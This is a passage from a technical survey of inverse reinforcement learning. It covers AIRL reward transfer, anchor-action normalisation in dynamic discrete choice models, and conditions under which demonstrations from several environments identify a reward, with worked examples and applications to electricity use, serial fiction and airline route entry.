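A small EPIC distance does come with a guarantee. Suppose an agent acts optimally for a learned reward in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Gleave and colleagues prove that its loss of true reward, compared with the best policy, is at most

16 K ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × (EPIC distance),

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward on the coverage distribution. K measures how much more often the two optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution includes it, and is at least 1.

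The bound is loose. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), and the bound exceeds that once the distance passes 1/8. If K were small, the bound could be informative for the rewards learned from labels or preferences, but not for either AIRL reward. The distance also gives no lower bound on the loss, since optimizing a bad reward loses nothing in an environment where actions have no effect.

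A reward can also be far from the true one and still pass every test in one kind of environment. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a grid of nine cells, with a distance of 0.27 between them. When moves always succeed, the two have the same optimal policy, so training agents on that grid would never show the difference. When the agent may slip, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour along the top row, with a penalty of 1, to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff.

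### Three results for one maze

The table shows how far the studies disagree. Its last column gives what share of the gap the state-only reward closed between the action-dependent AIRL reward and the true reward.

| Test | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | True reward | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Fu and colleagues | −31.2 | −8.82 | −8.45 | 98% |
| Maze, Qureshi and colleagues | −19.3 | −8.07 | −4.98 | 78% |
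| Maze, Gleave and colleagues | −29.0 | −22.7 | −6.59 | 28% |
| Ant, Fu and colleagues | −41.4 | 130.3 | 315.5 | 48% |
| Ant, Qureshi and colleagues | 46.1 | 175.5 | 432.7 | 33% |

Agents trained on the true reward score differently from one study to the next, so the environments or training settings must have differed, and scores are mainly comparable within a row. Even within a row, small differences mean little. In Gleave and colleagues' target maze, agents trained on the preference-based reward outscored those trained on the true reward by 1.55 points, which can only reflect how well the training went. That gap is about four times the 0.37 points that separated the state-only and true rewards in the original test.

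The gap between 98% and 28% is too large to dismiss in this way. The reward network may explain it. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so if it increases towards the goal along the expert's route, it increases in that direction throughout the maze, whereas a neural network can take arbitrary values away from the states that the learner visits. This could explain why Qureshi and colleagues' result was lower than Fu and colleagues', but the two studies differ in other ways, and nobody has shown that the network is the cause. Unstable training may also explain the gap, since Gleave and colleagues found that AIRL's rewards converged more slowly and less steadily than those learned from labels or preferences. However, Zhang and colleagues got good transfer when the wall moved, provided that they trained AIRL's learner with PPO.

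State-only rewards outperformed action-dependent ones in all five rows, with different code and different experts, so this is the better-supported finding. Whether a state-only AIRL reward is good enough to train a competent agent depends on implementation details that the theory does not cover.

### Methods that compete with AIRL on transfer

Later researchers still use AIRL as the main baseline, and most of their methods change either how the learner trains or what the reward has to match.

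- Off-policy AIRL, which Arnob proposed in 2020, trains the learner with an algorithm that reuses stored experience, so that it needs fewer steps in the environment.
- OPIRL, by Hoshino and colleagues, also reuses old experience. It combines AIRL with the idea of directly matching the distribution of states and actions that the expert visits.
- *f-IRL* drops the discriminator's special formula. It computes how a change in the reward would alter the divergence between the learner's and the expert's state distributions, and adjusts a fixed reward function by gradient descent.
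- Receding-horizon IRL, by Xu, Gao and Hsu, learns a cost that depends on the state. They designed it for high-dimensional systems with noise in both the demonstrations and the controls.
- BC-IRL, by Szot and colleagues, judges a reward by its product. It adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations, where maximum entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations themselves.
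- The dynamics-agnostic discriminator ensemble replaces the single discriminator with several, to make the reward depend less on the source dynamics and on the learner's current policy.

Zhang and colleagues report that three of these studies, on off-policy AIRL, OPIRL and receding-horizon IRL, found that AIRL transferred poorly when they ran it for comparison. The explanations they cite are the strictness of the decomposability condition and gaps in the proof that AIRL's training reaches the right equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues object that the comparisons put AIRL at a disadvantage by using an off-policy algorithm to learn the reward or PPO to retrain the agent in the target environment. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the favourable results, which also depend on a particular choice of algorithm.

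A better algorithm can fit the demonstrations more closely or produce a reward that is easier for an untrained policy to learn from. But it adds no information to the demonstrations, so it cannot resolve an ambiguity that the source environment leaves open.

### Reusing a reward learned from people

Researchers can look up a simulated expert's true reward but not a person's, so a reuse test on people has to compare predicted behaviour with real behaviour. Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026) set up such a test with smart-meter data from Italian homes in *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They sorted the households into 11 groups of between about 3,000 and 24,000 users and ran AIRL on four of the groups, separately for the early summers of 2021, 2022 and 2023. An action is the change in a household's consumption from one four-hour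 period to the next. The state includes the weather, recent consumption, and facts about the area such as incomes and the age of its buildings.

Their reward term depends on the action, and they discard the shaping term after training, as AIRL prescribes. To check that the reward generalises, they freeze it, train a new policy on it for the last two weeks of April or the first two weeks of August, and compare the result with the households' real consumption. This tests the reward separately from the policy trained alongside it, a control that the original maze experiment lacked. The main text describes the procedure but gives no scores.

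Passing this test would not show that the reward is right. A household's consumption responds to its actions the same way in August as in July, so the dynamics hardly change. Rewards that predict the same behaviour in the training weeks will therefore mostly predict the same behaviour in the adjacent weeks.

The ambiguity affects the curves of preferred consumption that Cofler and colleagues draw from the reward. They base each household's curve on the reward it gets, at each level of heat, for staying at each level of consumption. If the reward depends on actions, the households' behaviour does not constrain the reward for staying. Suppose consumption can be low or high and γ = 0.9. We could add 1 to the reward for staying high, subtract 9 from the reward for moving from low to high, and add 10 to the reward for moving from high to low. This is potential shaping, so the predicted behaviour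 stays the same, but the curve shifts towards higher consumption.

Cofler and colleagues accept that many rewards fit their data, and say they rely on comparisons between groups and between years because these are robust to the ambiguity. The comparisons would be robust if every training run absorbed the same shaping, but nothing in the method ensures that. One of their main findings is that the preferred consumption of the heaviest users in hot weather fell in 2022 and had only partly recovered by 2023. The meters show that this group's average consumption dropped from 0.337 kW in 2021 to 0.285 kW in 2023, but the learned rewards cannot establish whether its preferences changed in the way the curves suggest.

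## Rewards that depend on actions

People pay for a repair, a train ticket or a chapter of a novel only when they choose it, so a reward that describes these choices usually has to depend on the action. AIRL can fit an action-dependent reward term g(s,a) to them, but the demonstrations no longer determine how to divide f between g and the shaping term h. Economists encountered the same problem in the 1990s. They usually solve it by assuming that they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. AIRL's formula then determines every other reward.

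### What the split loses

Suppose transitions are deterministic and AIRL has reached its optimum, so that g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s) = log π(a|s) on every possible step. If we add any function u of the state to h, adding u(s) − γu(s') to g restores the equation. A state-only g permits this only if u has the same value at all successors of any given state. If g can depend on the action, u can be any function of the state, so the equation again leaves one number per state undetermined.

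Suppose a reader of a serial novel pays for the current chapter with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and h = 0 in the current chapter, the reward for reading is log 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 ≈ −3.39 if h is 3 in the next chapter, and about 2.01 if h is −3 there. The first reward describes someone who dislikes this chapter but pays for it to reach the next one, and the second describes someone who enjoys this chapter and expects little from what follows. Both fit the reader's choices equally well, but a publisher deciding which chapters to give away would need to know which is true.

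### One known reward in every state

A dynamic discrete choice model describes a person who repeatedly picks from a short list of actions, each of which affects later choices. Under the usual assumptions, the model's choice probabilities have the soft-optimal form, so they determine only the differences between Q-values in the same state. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that choice data cannot determine the reward without further restrictions. Machine learning researchers later took up this work, for example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017).

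An anchor action supplies the missing restrictions. With n states and k actions, it fixes n rewards and leaves n(k − 1) unknown, which is also the number of independent probabilities in the policy. To find the unknown rewards, apply Cao and colleagues' formula to the anchor a0 and rearrange it:

v(s) = r(s,a0) − log π(a0|s) + γE[v(s') | s,a0].

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics and the anchor's reward knows everything here except v. The equation has the same form as the value equation of an agent with only one action, so it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and that solution is the expert's soft value function. The remaining rewards follow from

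r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γE[v(s') | s,a] + v(s).

The term −log π(a0|s) equals V(s) − Q(s,a0), which is how much the expert gains by choosing freely in s instead of taking the anchor. So v(s) is the discounted sum of the anchor's rewards and these gains along a path that takes the anchor at every step.

The derivation allows random transitions and requires no links between states. Its assumption about the anchor replaces the state-only assumption and generally conflicts with it, because if all actions in a state have the same reward and the anchor's reward is zero, every reward is zero.

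### Leaving as the anchor

The equation for v is simplest when the anchor ends the task. Suppose the reader can leave the series for good, that leaving has a reward of zero, and that it leads to an absorbing state where h is zero. At AIRL's optimum, the step of leaving gives 0 + γ × 0 − h(s) = log π(exit|s), and therefore

h(s) = −log π(exit|s).

A chapter that readers seldom abandon thus has a high value. Substituting this h into the equation for any other action gives

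g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − log π(exit|s) + γE[log π(exit|s') | s,a].

Suppose the reader leaves with probability 0.2 at the current chapter and 0.1 at the next. Then h is 1.61 at the current chapter and 2.30 at the next. The reader can also wait, which keeps them at the current chapter.

| Action | Probability | Value of h afterwards | Reward g |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| wait | 0.3 | 1.61 | −1.04 |
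| read | 0.5 | 2.30 | −1.16 |

The reward for reading is −0.69 − 0.9 × 2.30 + 1.61 ≈ −1.16. This immediate reward is negative, but the next chapter is worth 2.07 after discounting, so reading is still worth 0.92 more than leaving. This difference equals log(0.5/0.2), as it should.

The condition that h is zero in the absorbing state matters because recordings usually stop when the reader leaves. If h were 10 there, it would be 9 higher in every chapter, and the rewards for reading and waiting would each be 0.9 higher. The fit would not change, but the learned reward would implicitly include 1 per period forever after the reader leaves.

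The estimate of h is imprecise for any chapter that readers seldom leave, just as it is when chapters are linked through rare actions. The error affects the rewards for reading and waiting in that chapter, and for any step that leads to it.

Random transitions are again a problem for the discriminator. An unrestricted g(s,a) could always fit the expert with h = 0, but the anchor rules out that solution unless everyone leaves immediately. If reading can lead to several states with different exit probabilities, the program therefore has to average h over next states, as it does with a state-only g.

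### Readers of serialised fiction

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) use an exit anchor in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (titled *How people consume content* in its 2025 version), a study of a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. According to *Selected Abstracts*, Lee's summary of the work, the data cover 15 months of reading and payments. The state includes the text of the chapters, which neural networks turn into a reward. Rawat and Rust describe the anchor's two constraints, which set g = 0 for leaving and h = 0 for the absorbing state that follows.

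Readers differ, and the data do not record who is patient and who would rather pay. Lee and colleagues therefore assume a few hidden groups, each with its own reward. econirl's *AIRL-Het* documents a version of the procedure for small problems. It gives each group k its own g, h and policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each reader belongs to each group. This is proportional to the group's share of readers times the probability that the group's policy assigns to all of that reader's choices.
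2. For each group, train an AIRL discriminator on the recorded steps, weighting each reader's steps by the reader's probability of belonging to the group. After every update, reset g(exit) and the absorbing state's h to zero.
3. Solve for the group's soft-optimal policy under its new reward, and repeat from the first step until the likelihood of the data stops changing.

Suppose two groups of readers are equally large, and at a locked chapter, readers in the first group pay with probability 0.6 and readers in the second with probability 0.2. A reader who pays three times in a row is then 27 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, so the first group's discriminator gives this reader's steps a weight of 0.96.

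Lee and colleagues find two groups, which they call Pay & Read and Wait & Read, that account for most reading and nearly all purchases. They then use the learned rewards to predict the effect of other prices and waiting times. Free access can raise a reader's later purchases, especially among those willing to pay a lot, because it keeps them reading through weaker episodes that might have made them stop. They predict that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would bring in more revenue while preserving overall reading. Longer delays before free access can make readers more likely to pay.

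Rawat and Rust also report a field experiment in which the model, fitted to the control group, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the control group, since a model with the wrong rewards can fit that group just as well.

econirl's *Serialized-Content Example* notes that the original data are proprietary, so the library tests its version on invented readers whose true rewards it knows. In one test with 61 states and two groups, it sorted 89.5% of trajectories correctly, and the learned policies came within 0.06 of the true ones in total variation. A harder test appears in econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types*. There, 250 simulated viewers choose among three categories of content or leave. Half keep watching the same category, and half tire of it quickly. The table gives the distance between learned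 and true policies, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| Method | Viewers who stick to a category | Viewers who switch |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored AIRL, two groups | 0.331 | 0.640 |
| AIRL, one group | 0.364 | 0.960 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, one group | 0.094 | 0.892 |

The anchored method assigned 99.6% of viewers to the right group, but its policies were still far from the true ones, at a distance of 0.640. That distance does not support the page's conclusion that the method recovers both types. Sorting viewers is easier than recovering their policies, because it only requires each viewer's choices to be more probable under the right policy than under the other. Both anchors were correct by design, so incorrect anchors cannot explain the errors.

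### When the anchor is wrong

Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known reward "far from innocuous". The anchor supplies exactly as many restrictions as are missing, so none is left over to test it. If an analyst assumes that leaving has a reward of zero but its true reward is c(s), then h comes out too low by c(s), and the learned reward is

r(s,a) + γE[c(s') | s,a] − c(s).

The error is potential shaping with c as the potential. The model still fits the choices perfectly, but its predictions can be wrong when the dynamics change.

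Suppose the next chapter in the earlier example ends on a cliffhanger, so leaving there has a true reward of −1. Readers rarely leave there partly because leaving is unpleasant, but the analyst takes their staying as a sign that the rest of the story is good. The analyst therefore values the next chapter at 2.30 instead of 1.30 and puts the reward for reading the current chapter at −1.16 instead of −0.26.

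Suppose the platform can now send readers to another story after the current chapter. In that story, the true reward for leaving is zero and readers leave with probability 0.2, so the state has a value of 1.61.

| | Odds of reading against leaving |
|---|---|
| Observed before the change | 2.5 |
| Predicted with the wrong anchor | 1.3 |
| True odds after the change | 3.3 |

The analyst would advise against a change that in fact makes people read more.

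The usual reply is that many predictions do not depend on the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), which shows that important classes of predictions remain correct under a wrong normalisation. One such class follows from the formula above. If the dynamics stay the same and the platform adds a known amount to the reward of some action, adding that amount to the learned reward gives a correctly shaped version of the new true reward. A discount worth 0.5 to the reader at the current chapter raises the odds of reading from 2.5 to 4.1 under either anchor. Removing an action is also safe. Halving only the reward for reading is not, because it also halves the shaping term in that reward and leaves the shaping terms for the other actions unchanged.

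By this standard, Lee and colleagues' predictions about pricing are safer than their predictions about delays. A price change mainly alters the reward for reading, and its estimated size in units of reward is correct if the value of leaving does not depend on the price. A longer delay alters the dynamics because readers wait longer for the next free episode. Even with a longer delay, a false anchor does no harm if leaving is the only way to end the series and the anchor's error is the same in every chapter, but cliffhangers make a constant error doubtful.

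With Kumar and Sudhir, Lee studied delays without a learned reward, using a natural experiment in which a US platform shortened the waits for 10,000 series with over a million users. *Selected Abstracts* reports that readers consumed more when waits were shorter. Moderate cuts in waiting time could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could lead readers to replace paid reading with free reading, though less so in series with strong cliffhangers.

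econirl's test with 61 states shows a similar difference between types of prediction. The test measured regret, the value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. For the group with worse results, regret was 0.015 after a change in rewards and 0.007 after the removal of an action, but 0.119 after a change in transitions. The anchors were correct, but training left errors in h. When g compensates for such errors, they act as shaping, so they would matter most when transitions change.

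### Deep PQR

An anchor can also be used outside the discriminator. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) uses AIRL only to estimate the expert's policy and discards the reward AIRL learns. PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward, which the method estimates in that order. The anchor is usually an action such as doing nothing, with a reward of zero, and it need not end the task.

After estimating the policy, the program finds the Q-function of the anchor action, a0. It takes the recorded steps on which the expert chose a0 and repeatedly fits a neural network to the known reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then adds log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s) to the anchor's Q-value to get the Q-value of every other action a. Another network estimates the average value of the next state, and the program subtracts the discounted estimate from each Q-value to get the reward.

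Geng and colleagues prove that the result is the true reward if the policy and the transition probabilities are exact, even when transitions are random. They also bound the error when both are estimates. If every log-probability is accurate to within ε, the policy contributes at most 2ε/(1 − γ) to the error at temperature 1, or 20ε when γ is 0.9. With an exit anchor, which ends the task, and known transitions, the formula for g contains only three log-probabilities. Mistakes in the policy therefore do not accumulate along a path, and the error is at most (2 + γ)ε, or 2.9ε for the same γ.

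In simulations with 50,000 recorded steps and a nonlinear reward, Deep PQR recovered the reward more accurately than AIRL, maximum entropy IRL and a method that assumes a linear reward. Only Deep PQR used the fact that the anchor action's reward was zero, so Geng and colleagues adjusted the other methods' estimates to make the anchor's reward zero too. Even with this adjustment, the comparison favours Deep PQR more than it may seem to. If the adjustment subtracts the anchor's estimated reward in each state, a state-only AIRL reward becomes zero for every action. For an action-dependent reward, the subtraction removes Φ(s) but leaves the differences in expected Φ(s') between each action and the anchor. Solving the anchor equation for each method's policy would have removed all the shaping.

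Geng and colleagues also applied the method to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 routes between U.S. metropolitan areas to enter, with staying out as the anchor. The learned rewards predicted entry better than the linear method did. The five most rewarding routes for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. When Geng and colleagues raised the number of non-stop competitors on each route from 5 to 9, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. The researchers suspect that unrecorded factors distort the estimate for American.

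The anchor may be wrong here as well. An airline that stays off a route may lose connecting passengers to the rivals that fly it, and may lose more when there are more rivals. Staying out would then have a negative reward that varies with the state, and the estimates would not measure the profit from entering.

### Estimators without a discriminator

Once an anchor fixes the reward, adversarial training is one way to estimate the remaining quantities, but several recent methods avoid it. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) proposes GLADIUS, which learns from recorded choices alone. One neural network represents Q(s,a) and another the expected value of the next state. Training makes the observed choices likely while penalising violations of the equation that links Q, the reward and the next state's value. After training, the reward of any action is its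 Q-value minus the discounted output of the second network.

The second network corrects for a problem caused by random transitions, similar to the one they cause for AIRL's discriminator. A squared error computed from a single observed next state includes the variance of that state's value, so GLADIUS estimates this variance and subtracts it. Rawat and Rust report that, if the two networks can represent the true functions, the method provably converges to the best solution, and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T and 1/N for T training steps and N observations. Kang and colleagues also argue that methods such as GAIL leave Q undetermined for states and actions outside the expert's data.

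van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, aim to avoid both adversarial training and repeated solution of the decision problem. A classifier can estimate the expert's action probabilities, and regressions can then estimate the averages over next states. Any standard machine learning method can do either job.

Rawat and Rust credit van der Laan and colleagues with a more general normalisation as well. Instead of knowing the reward of one action, the analyst names a policy ν whose average reward is zero in every state. Averaging Cao and colleagues' formula over ν gives

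v(s) = Σₐ ν(a|s) [−log π(a|s) + γE[v(s') | s,a]],

which again has one solution. A zero-reward anchor is the special case where ν always picks the same action. The general form suits a problem where no single action has a known reward but the analyst can defend an average, such as a rule that gains and losses cancel out when someone chooses at random. A false average causes the same trouble as a false anchor, since it also shapes the reward without affecting the fit.

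## Demonstrations from several environments

An observer can avoid assuming that the reward is state-only, or that some action has a known reward, by also watching the same expert under different dynamics or with a different discount factor. Suppose someone keeps pressing a button that takes them to a pleasant room. One recording can't show whether they like the button or the room, but a second recording made after the buttons are rewired can. This approach still assumes that the expert has the same reward in both recordings, plans correctly for each environment, and chooses with a known temperature.

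### Two rooms and two buttons

In either room, X or Y, button a leads to X and button b leads to Y. Being in Y gives 2 more reward than being in X, and pressing b gives 0.9 less reward than pressing a. The next room depends only on the button, so V(Y) exceeds V(X) by exactly 2. With γ = 0.9, the expert's log-odds of b against a are 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9 in both rooms, and the expert presses b with probability 0.71. The expert would behave the same way if both rooms gave equal reward and pressing b gave 0.9 more reward than pressing a.

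Swapping the wires, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X, changes the log-odds to −0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = −2.7. The swap reverses the effect of the rooms on the expert's choice but not the effect of the buttons. The average of the two log-odds, 0.9 and −2.7, is therefore the buttons' contribution, −0.9. Half their difference is the rooms' contribution, 1.8, and dividing it by γ gives the gap of 2.

Demonstrations from a less patient expert would also determine the gap between the rooms. With the original wiring and γ = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.1. Lowering the discount factor by 0.4 lowers the log-odds by 0.8, so the gap must again be 2.

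### The value-distinguishing condition

Cao and colleagues generalise this to any pair of environments with the same states and actions. Their formula for candidate rewards applies to each expert separately, and since the experts share a reward, the two results must agree:

log π₁(a|s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')|s,a] + v₁(s) = log π₂(a|s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')|s,a] + v₂(s).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the experts' unknown value functions, and E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

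Two solutions can differ only by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')|s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')|s,a] for every s and a.

Each side of the equation is a shaping term averaged over the dynamics of its own environment. An error in the reward is therefore consistent with both experts' behavior only if it is a shaping term in both environments. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation forces at least one of w₁ and w₂ to be constant, in which case the other is constant too.

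They prove (Theorem 2) that if the pair is value-distinguishing, either no reward explains both experts or the reward is identified up to a constant. In the proof, the equations determine v₁ up to a constant, and substituting v₁ into the formula for candidate rewards gives r up to a constant.

Demonstrations from several environments can show that the assumptions are wrong, because it is possible that no reward fits them all. An anchor action provides no such check. The two-room example has four log-odds, one for each room under each wiring, and three unknowns apart from the constant. Because there is one more equation than there are unknowns, the difference between the log-odds in X and in Y must be the same under both wirings. If it isn't, the experts do not share a reward or do not follow the model.

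Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a computable test. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁T₁ next to I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. They stack these blocks for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For three experts, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

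In the two-room example the rank is 3, as required. The earlier example with states S, A and B can never meet the rank condition with two experts, because it has only four state-action pairs and the matrix would need rank 5. Most larger problems have enough equations. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one had the required rank of 35. A 100-cell grid also met the condition when its two versions differed only in how often a random step replaced the intended one (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

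### Changing only the discount factor

If the two experts share their dynamics and differ only in patience, the equation for undetected errors becomes

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s') | s,a] for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same average over next states after every action. With one expert, an undetected error in a state-only reward had to meet the same requirement. If the action-difference matrix has rank |S| − 1, then u is constant, and so is w₁ − w₂. Because the two discount factors differ, w₁ and w₂ must then each be constant, so the reward is identified. If some non-constant u meets the requirement, solving for w₁ and w₂ gives an undetected error. This explains why Rolland and colleagues find the same condition in both problems.

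A second discount factor can therefore replace the state-only assumption, but it cannot make up for a missing link between states. On the chessboard grid without a "stay" action, the reward remains ambiguous even with demonstrations from both patient and impatient experts. The 100-cell grid passes the test because an agent that walks into the boundary stays in its cell.

Two real people rarely differ only in their discount factors, and the observer would have to know both factors. Changes in the environment are easier to document. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt to a changing environment, since environments in economics and finance change constantly.

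### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues' negative result for exogenous variables, such as the weather, also follows from the equation for undetected errors. A mistaken bonus for rain is shaping in every environment where the agent doesn't affect the weather, even if some environments are wetter than others. Adding experts from such environments therefore can't reveal the mistake, but the mistake does no harm in a new environment of the same kind.

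Rolland and colleagues prove (Theorem 11) that a partly identified reward transfers if and only if every error that is shaping in both source environments is also shaping in the target. Equivalently, observing a third expert in the target would add no information about the reward. If the condition fails, some reward fits both source experts perfectly but produces a suboptimal policy in the target.

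Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with 400 states. Each state is a cell and a wind direction, and the wind pushes the agent one extra step. No number of experts makes the reward identifiable. But after four experts had acted under different wind distributions, a fifth added no information, and an agent trained on the learned reward matched the true optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four reflects the number of wind directions.

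Rolland and colleagues' second test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The stacked matrix had rank 552, far below the required 799. Even so, a reward learned from two firms with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 transferred to a firm with shocks of size 0.6. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, they could recover it exactly, with no constant left undetermined.

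Demonstrations at two discount factors are also enough to predict behaviour at any third one if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same place whether it takes that action before or after another. The prediction still worked on a grid, where the edges keep moves from commuting exactly.

### Why a passing rank is not enough

Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for estimated dynamics. If each action's estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true matrix in spectral norm, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stacked matrix should exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. The margin accounts for errors in the dynamics but not in the policies.

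In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the rank condition holds but an observer with limited demonstrations can still be badly misled. The example has states 0 and 1, two actions, γ = 0.9, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In one source environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

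Suppose the observer learns the opposite of the true reward. This reversed reward fits the first expert perfectly, because that expert's actions have no effect and it chooses evenly under either reward. It also nearly fits the second expert. If β is 0.01, that expert takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498 under the true reward and 0.502 under the reversed one. An observer would need about 12,000 visits to state 0 to bring the standard error down to the size of this difference. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect on the next state, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in discounted value, including the entropy bonus.

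Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The averaged shaping terms of one environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Demonstrations from one expert narrow the reward down to a copy of this subspace, shifted to pass through the true reward. Demonstrations from two experts narrow it down to the intersection of their shifted copies. Any two such subspaces share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The *second principal angle* is the smallest angle left after setting aside that shared direction, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

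Errors in the policies turn each subspace into a band. Two bands overlap in a small region if they cross at nearly a right angle, and in a long, thin one if they are almost parallel. The table gives the angle for the two-room example when the original expert, with log-odds of 0.9, is paired with each of three others. Its last column shows how much the estimated gap between the rooms changes if one log-odds is off by 0.03.

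| Second expert | Log-odds of b against a | Angle | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires swapped | −2.7 | 84° | 0.02 |
| Same wires, γ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 15° | 0.08 |
| Buttons go to the wrong room 1% of the time | 0.864 | 0.6° | 1.7 |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but the last one is almost useless because an error of 1.7 is nearly as large as the gap.

### Guarantees based on angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if an agent trained on it loses at most ε in true reward plus entropy bonus under every dynamics in the set. Unlike Fu and colleagues' definition of a disentangled reward, this definition allows small losses.

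Suppose the observer finds a reward under which both experts are within δ of optimal. Theorem 3.10 then guarantees that the loss under any dynamics at all is at most

δ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants that describe how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. If η and σ are the same for each pair, the bound is about 18,000 times larger for the slightly faulty buttons than for the swapped wires.

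Theorem 3.11 covers a reward learned from one expert. Its loss in a target environment is at most

(2/η) × max{2δ/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the allowed class and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target. More demonstrations reduce δ but not the second term, which depends only on how far the dynamics have changed. So an environment almost identical to the source is a poor choice for a second set of demonstrations but a safe place to reuse the reward. The faulty buttons are an example of both.

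These guarantees are very loose. For the usual entropy bonus, the constant in the two-expert bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a temperature of 1, the product of just two of its factors is about two trillion. The bound worsens as the temperature falls, because a nearly deterministic expert seldom takes the actions whose frequencies would reveal the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether the constants can be improved. With a different regulariser, the Tsallis entropy, the growth is polynomial instead of exponential.

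Their experiments support ranking environments by angle, which is more useful than the size of the bound. Two experts acted on a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers varied the wind's strength and used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments less alike and increased the angle. It also brought the learned reward closer to the true one and improved transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

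### Choosing environments with AIRL

An observer who can alter the environment can look for pairs with large angles, or more generally for environments that expose the remaining errors. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an early version of this idea in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to Cao and colleagues' summary, a learner that chooses the environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. The scale stays unknown because the expert in the 2017 paper has no entropy bonus. The result assumes that the learner sees the expert's full policy in each environment.

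*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a small number of demonstrations instead. The learner keeps a collection of rewards that are plausible given the data so far. For each environment it could build, it estimates how much the best compromise policy would lose, on average, compared with policies tailored to each plausible reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this loss is greatest. An environment that no policy can solve scores close to zero, because the tailored policies do little better there than the compromise. Uncertainty about states that no good policy would visit also adds almost nothing to the score.

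In one test, the expert walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava, and the learner may move the walls. If the maze never changes, the expert always visits the same goal and the learner never discovers the others. The learner located all three goals after three mazes by blocking the ones it already knew, with two demonstrations in each maze. Three mazes with randomly placed walls did not reveal all the goals.

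For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues extend AIRL. Each environment i gets its own policy, discriminator and shaping term hᵢ, but all of them share one reward term g:

fᵢ(s,s') = g(s) + γhᵢ(s') − hᵢ(s).

This fits the theory well, because state values depend on the environment but the goal does not. Kleine Buening and colleagues make g depend only on the state, but Theorem 2 implies that this restriction is unnecessary. If g could also depend on the action and transitions were deterministic, the discriminators' joint optimum would satisfy the same equations that hold for two or more experts with a shared reward. A value-distinguishing pair of environments would then determine g up to a constant.

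The experiments compared three ways of collecting 50 demonstrations, using a continuous maze and three simulated robots. One version of AIRL selected the environments for its demonstrations, another drew them at random, and ordinary AIRL used a single environment. New agents were then trained on each learned reward in ten unseen environments with different walls, gravity or body parts. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

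| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
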